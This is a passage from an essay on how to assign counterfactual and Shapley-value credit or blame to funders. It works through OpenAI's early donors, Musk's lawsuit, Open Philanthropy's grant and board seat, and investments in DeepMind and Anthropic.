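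If we count only Ryoshi and Buterin, both were indispensable, so each has a counterfactual credit of 100 and a Shapley value of 50. Ryoshi meets our test for inclusion because he could have independently decided to withhold the tokens. But if the purpose is to thank people for helping the institute, his motive is a good reason to leave his share unassigned, as we did with L2. Buterin could have kept or destroyed the tokens, but he chose to give them away.

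The cash came from people who bought the tokens as a trade rather than a donation. They deserve little credit for what the institute did with their money, but they could have spent it on something else. Existing holders may also have lost money. Shiba Inu's total market value fell by nearly $4 billion after Buterin's gift to the Indian fund, although much of that loss was on paper and prices could recover. Any lasting losses that the institute's sales caused buyers and holders should count as a cost of the gift.

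## Worked case: OpenAI and other AI companies, where the effect may be harmful

OpenAI's first donors funded a laboratory that both built AI and studied its dangers, so people disagree about whether they deserve credit or blame. To assign either, we first need to know who paid, how much, and who would have paid instead.

### The billion dollars OpenAI announced

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought a number like that would sound hopeless. He suggested announcing $1 billion and told them, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

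Donors gave the nonprofit $133.2 million from its launch through 2021, according to TechStory, which draws on tax filings. That is about 13% of the announced sum. YC Research, one of the named backers, gave nothing. OpenAI's figures are similar, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The reported total of Musk's donations to OpenAI has shrunk over the years. He wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, and *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) reports that he lowered the claim to $50 million. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports a ruling that put the total at over $44 million. In April 2026 he testified that it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

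The court order *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw, has the best breakdown of Musk's contributions. The total was about $38 million, of which $12.7 million was rent for OpenAI's offices. The other $25.3 million is roughly five of the $5 million quarterly gifts he was making in 2016 and 2017.

Reporters had found only about $15 million in public filings, according to CCStartup. Musk's money first went through a charity that sponsored OpenAI while it waited for tax-exempt status, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists Fidelity Charitable, which administers such funds for many people, among OpenAI's major donors. We should credit the donors behind that money, who may include Musk.

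His proportional share depends heavily on what we compare his money with:

| Compared with | Musk's share |
|---|---|
| The $1 billion announced in 2015 | 4% |
| All donations through 2021 | 29% |
| "Early seed funding", in his lawsuit | 60% |
| Cash received by November 2017, by his own estimate | 70% |

The 60% figure comes from Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026), which gives it alongside the full $38 million. But nearly $10 million of that was rent Musk paid after leaving the board in February 2018, so the 60% and the $38 million may cover different periods. The 70% figure comes from Brockman's notes of a meeting, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk complained at the meeting that he had expected to be one donor among several, and that people named on the website hadn't contributed.

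### Pledges, payments and help in kind

A pledge can have effects even if nobody pays it. The $1 billion figure probably helped OpenAI recruit researchers who had secure jobs elsewhere, and Musk deserves some credit for that. But it may also have discouraged other donors, since a laboratory with $1 billion seems to have no room for more funding. Musk's promise to cover any shortfall was an offer of full funging, so the small gifts from OpenAI's other named backers are weak evidence that they would have refused to replace him.

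In-kind help needs its own column because nobody knows what an introduction is worth in dollars. Musk claims in his lawsuit that he recruited staff, introduced the founders to useful people and made the project credible. He also gave OpenAI nearly $250,000 worth of Tesla cars in 2017. Microsoft supplied discounted computing power in 2016 in return for being named a sponsor. Altman's $3.75 million began as a loan, which he later forgave. He testified that he also gave early employees equity worth several times as much.

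OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk had several of its researchers spend significant time on Tesla's self-driving program, and that he then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. If we credit Musk for the people he brought to OpenAI, we should also subtract credit for those he hired away.

### What a court accepted as Musk's share

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50% to 75% of the value of OpenAI's nonprofit to Musk. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the four things Wazzan considered: Musk's share of donations before he left in 2018, the stake the founders had considered giving him in a for-profit OpenAI, his stake in his own company xAI, and his non-cash help.

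Only the first of these resembles any of our three rules. The two ownership stakes suggest what Musk might have bargained for, but they don't show what OpenAI would have achieved without him. OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) objected that the method ignored causation. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, replied that a damages expert may assume liability and leave causation to other witnesses. That is sensible in a trial, but it means we can't use the 50% to 75% as counterfactual credit.

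Wazzan also hadn't separated money from other help. When asked how much of the range came from non-cash contributions, he answered, "All of it is attributed to all of it." The judge allowed the estimate anyway, because her task was to decide whether the jury could hear it. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit* quotes her as saying she did not really find it convincing.

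Wazzan gave early donations more weight than later ones, but he couldn't say when OpenAI had become established enough for the extra weight to stop. OpenAI raised this objection, and it applies to seed funders generally. In our first example, we assumed that S was indispensable. For a real organization, we need to show from records of the time that it couldn't have opened or paid its staff without the seed funder's money.

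The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal article that follows the case into August, says that Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. The judge had not ruled on the request, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing alongside court-ordered mediation. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports an appeal by xAI in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

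The sworn testimony and old emails are still useful. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, so I give more weight to documents from 2015 to 2018 and to statements that go against the speaker's own interests.

### Would OpenAI have started or survived without each donor?

Musk testified about OpenAI, "Without me, it would not exist." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman called Musk a "critical contributor," even though Altman had a strong incentive to play down Musk's role. But Altman and Brockman were already planning to raise $100 million. Without Musk, they might have opened a smaller laboratory, though they would have found it harder to attract leading researchers.

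To credit Musk only as a funder, we imagine that he still helped to found OpenAI but gave it no money. Suppose a replacement funder would have supported a laboratory half as valuable, so d is 0.5. If we ignore the other uses of the replacement's money, Musk's credit for the first two years is 100 − 50r units. This falls from 90 to 70 units as r rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

Musk's later record is unusually informative because he stopped paying. In September 2017, during a dispute over control, he told the other founders that he would no longer fund OpenAI unless they committed to stay. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and operations. OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its goal but more than twice the $20 million a year that Musk had been giving. So by then other donors could replace his quarterly gifts. This doesn't show that they would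 have done so in 2016, when OpenAI had no results and few staff.

This case also shows that a written offer can be weak evidence. Musk's 2015 promise to cover any shortfall is the kind of evidence we ranked highest, and taken literally it made every other donor replaceable, but it lasted less than two years. We should treat the promise as conditional on Musk's confidence in the other founders and lower r for the other donors.

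Hoffman has a good claim to have kept OpenAI going in late 2017. According to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman testified that after Musk stopped giving, they were running OpenAI "on a shoestring" and had very little cash left. But Brockman wrote in his notes from November 2017 that more money would not make them move faster at that point, and that they would need at most $150 million for 2018. Hoffman's money may already have arrived by then, so the two accounts are compatible, but Brockman's notes make me less sure that OpenAI was close to shutting down.

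We have no good reason to think that any of the smaller donors was indispensable. Thiel was on the list of backers in 2015, and Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer, but neither fact shows how much they paid. Until there is a record of their payments, they shouldn't get a share.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million and its board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, four times what it had given to the whole field by the previous summer. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and a smaller part from the money. It noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue.

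The main thing to estimate is therefore how much the seat changed OpenAI's decisions. Suppose OpenAI faced one major decision, and the safer option was worth 1,000 units more than the alternative. If Karnofsky's presence raised the chance that OpenAI chose the safer option from 40% to 42%, the seat was worth 20 units.

The 40% has to include the influence of everyone else who cared about safety. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano already worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. They could have passed on many of his arguments without any grant. If we left them out and started from 30%, we would credit the seat with 120 units, six times the correct amount. These relationships, which Open Philanthropy disclosed, are also a reason for an outside assessment of what the partnership achieved.

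The right comparison may be with a smaller research grant and no board seat, rather than with no grant at all. That alternative was realistic because OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership. Credit for the board seat should cover only what it added beyond the smaller grant.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Answering that would take records of particular decisions, showing what Karnofsky argued for, who opposed him, and what the board then did, because his presence alone does not show that he made a difference.

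The money may have mattered more than Open Philanthropy expected. If Musk had given about $28 million by November 2017, including rent, and was right that this was 70% of the total, all other donors had given only about $12 million. Open Philanthropy's first payment would have been most of that. A second payment of $10 million in 2018 would have been a fifth of the money OpenAI raised that year. Any added importance is part of the grant's counterfactual effect, but it is little evidence of Open Philanthropy's foresight, because nobody could have known in March 2017 that Musk would stop giving six months later.

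Whether that part counts as credit or blame depends on what OpenAI did with the money. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI.

### Investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Some of the same people bought shares in AI companies. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were early investors in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later acquired. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Investors may profit from their shares, so we also have to count the good or harm they do with that money.

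Tallinn has said that Anthropic's founders could certainly have raised the same amount at least as easily without him, perhaps at a better valuation. In his view, they simply didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He thinks pointing to investors who shared their concerns may have helped them recruit, but he isn't sure.

He is also unsure whether investing was good. He worried at the time that it would signal approval of the company, and discussed this with Yudkowsky beforehand. Looking back, he doesn't think declining would clearly have been better. He says his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and argues that this gives him more to donate if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most needed.

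Commercial investors would probably have replaced him, but "certainly" seems too strong to me, and I would put r between 0.8 and 0.95. By March 2021, Microsoft had agreed to put $3 billion into OpenAI, so large companies were willing to pay for this kind of research, and Anthropic's founders had helped to build what Microsoft was paying for. However, the largest investment in Anthropic's second round was $500 million from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was another donor interested in AI safety, so it doesn't show what ordinary venture capitalists would have done.

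A few years earlier, r would have been much lower. When the investor Vinod Khosla put $50 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, he sent his own backers a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the investment looked (Fortune (2026)). It was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. OpenAI's unusual structure, which capped investors' profits, may have put off others who would have bought ordinary shares. DeepMind sold ordinary shares, but it was raising money years before anyone had seen a modern language model. If its first investors had declined, they were far from certain to be replaced, so they bear more of the responsibility for what followed, good or bad.

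Small differences in r matter a lot if the company does harm. Suppose it does 100 units of harm, and an investor spends his profits on safety work that does 10 units of good. Ignoring everything else, his net effect is 10 − 100(1 − r). He does more good than harm only if r is above 0.9, and 0.9 is within the range I gave for Anthropic.

Replacement investors might also have changed the company. Suppose that r is 0.9 and that Anthropic would have done 120 units of harm with venture capitalists in charge. The expected harm is 108 units without the safety-minded investor and 100 with him, so his investment prevented 8. But if the venture capitalists he displaced put their money into a rival that does 10 units of harm, he is responsible for 9 of those in expectation, because there was a 10% chance that they would have backed the rival anyway. Before counting his profits, his net effect is 1 extra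 unit of harm.

### The argument over whether these companies helped

People who supported safety-minded laboratories generally assumed that someone would build very capable AI. OpenAI's founders agreed that "someone other than Google" should do it and that safety should be a first-class requirement. Open Philanthropy argued that if such AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory at the forefront would have far more influence over the outcome than a group that only studied the risks. The laboratory could employ the best researchers, make safety work respectable among them, and inform governments when policy became urgent. On this view, refusing to support such laboratories would have left the technology to people who cared less about safety.

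Critics reply that each new laboratory gives the others another competitor to stay ahead of. One critic told Tallinn that the people worried about AI should instead have coordinated to avoid helping start another such company. By investing, they also endorsed the company, which made it awkward to criticize later. Stuart Russell, as Musk's expert witness, argued that AI companies have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks. Musk testified that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and admitted that this applied to xAI.

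One fairly solid fact in the critics' favor is that OpenAI, after creating a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The donors had therefore paid to assemble the staff and intellectual property that commercial investors then bought into. Microsoft's chief technology officer anticipated this in a 2018 email, wondering whether the big donors knew that OpenAI planned to build a closed, for-profit business on the talent they had paid to bring together.

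That doesn't show the result was harmful. If Google would have built similar systems a few months later, the donors gave up little time and may have gained a more careful competitor, but if it would have held back for years, they gave up a lot of time. OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google's lead, which came partly from DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind's first investors may have helped create the competition that later funders treated as inevitable. But Kahn traces Musk's concern about AI, like Tallinn's, to investing in DeepMind, so the investment may also have led to much of their later giving to safety work.

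### How the rules treat harm

All three rules work with negative numbers, so the calculus example can be repeated with a loss in place of a discovery. Suppose ten companies each release the same dangerous technology, and any one release would have caused the full loss of 100 units. Each company's counterfactual blame is zero, because the loss would have happened without it. In the Shapley calculation, the company that comes first in the order adds the whole loss and the others add nothing. Each company comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 10 units of blame.

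A company still deciding whether to release needs the counterfactual figure, which is zero if the other nine are certain to go ahead, because holding back alone would prevent nothing. The Shapley figure is more useful afterwards, because it assigns each company a share of the blame even if each can say that the others would have released anyway. The ten together have counterfactual blame of 100, so an agreement among them not to release would have been very valuable.

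Suppose one investor funds a harmful company, and nine others would certainly have funded it if he hadn't. The Shapley value again assigns 10 units to each of the ten. When we assigned credit, we left the shares of those who didn't pay unassigned. Doing the same with blame would leave 90 units with nobody, and an investor could reduce his blame by naming more rivals who would have funded the company. For blame, it is better to report the investor's share alongside the total harm, so that readers can see how much his blame is reduced because others would have invested.

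When nobody knows whether the total is good or bad, we can calculate the shares first and leave the sign open. Take Musk, OpenAI's other early donors, and its later commercial investors. Suppose that OpenAI would have had no large effect without the commercial investors, and that they would have had nothing to invest in without at least some donors. With only Musk and the investors, it would have had 80% of its actual effect, and with only the other donors and the investors, 50%. The Shapley shares are then 30% for Musk, 15% for the other donors and 55% for the investors:

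| | Total effect +100 | Total effect −100 | 60% chance of +100, 40% chance of −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 30 | −30 | −6 |
| Other early donors | 15 | −15 | −3 |
| Commercial investors | 55 | −55 | −11 |

In the last column, the expected total is 60 − 80 = −20. If the chance of a good outcome were 70%, the total would be +10 and everyone would get credit. The break-even chance is two in three. So a modest disagreement about OpenAI's prospects is enough to switch all the funders from credit to blame without changing their shares.

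The shares stay fixed only if each funder's presence changes the good and the harm by the same proportion. Open Philanthropy tried to change the ratio of good to harm. Additivity lets us divide the two effects separately and add the results. Suppose OpenAI's safety work was worth 60 units and its contribution to a race did 80 units of harm, for a total of −20. If Open Philanthropy's share was 20% of the safety work but only 5% of the harm, it gets 12 − 4 = 8 units of credit, even though OpenAI did more harm than good. But if the board seat achieved nothing and the money mostly sped up research, Open Philanthropy gets blame under the same method.

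How much foresight a funder showed again depends on what the funder knew when paying. In 2016, OpenAI was a nonprofit that planned to share its research, and a donor could not easily have predicted what it would become. By September 2017, Musk was writing that he might be a fool providing free money for a startup. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, a year and a half after it announced its for-profit subsidiary. If OpenAI's effect has been harmful, his last payments are harder to excuse than his first, although they were much smaller and another donor could more easily have replaced them.
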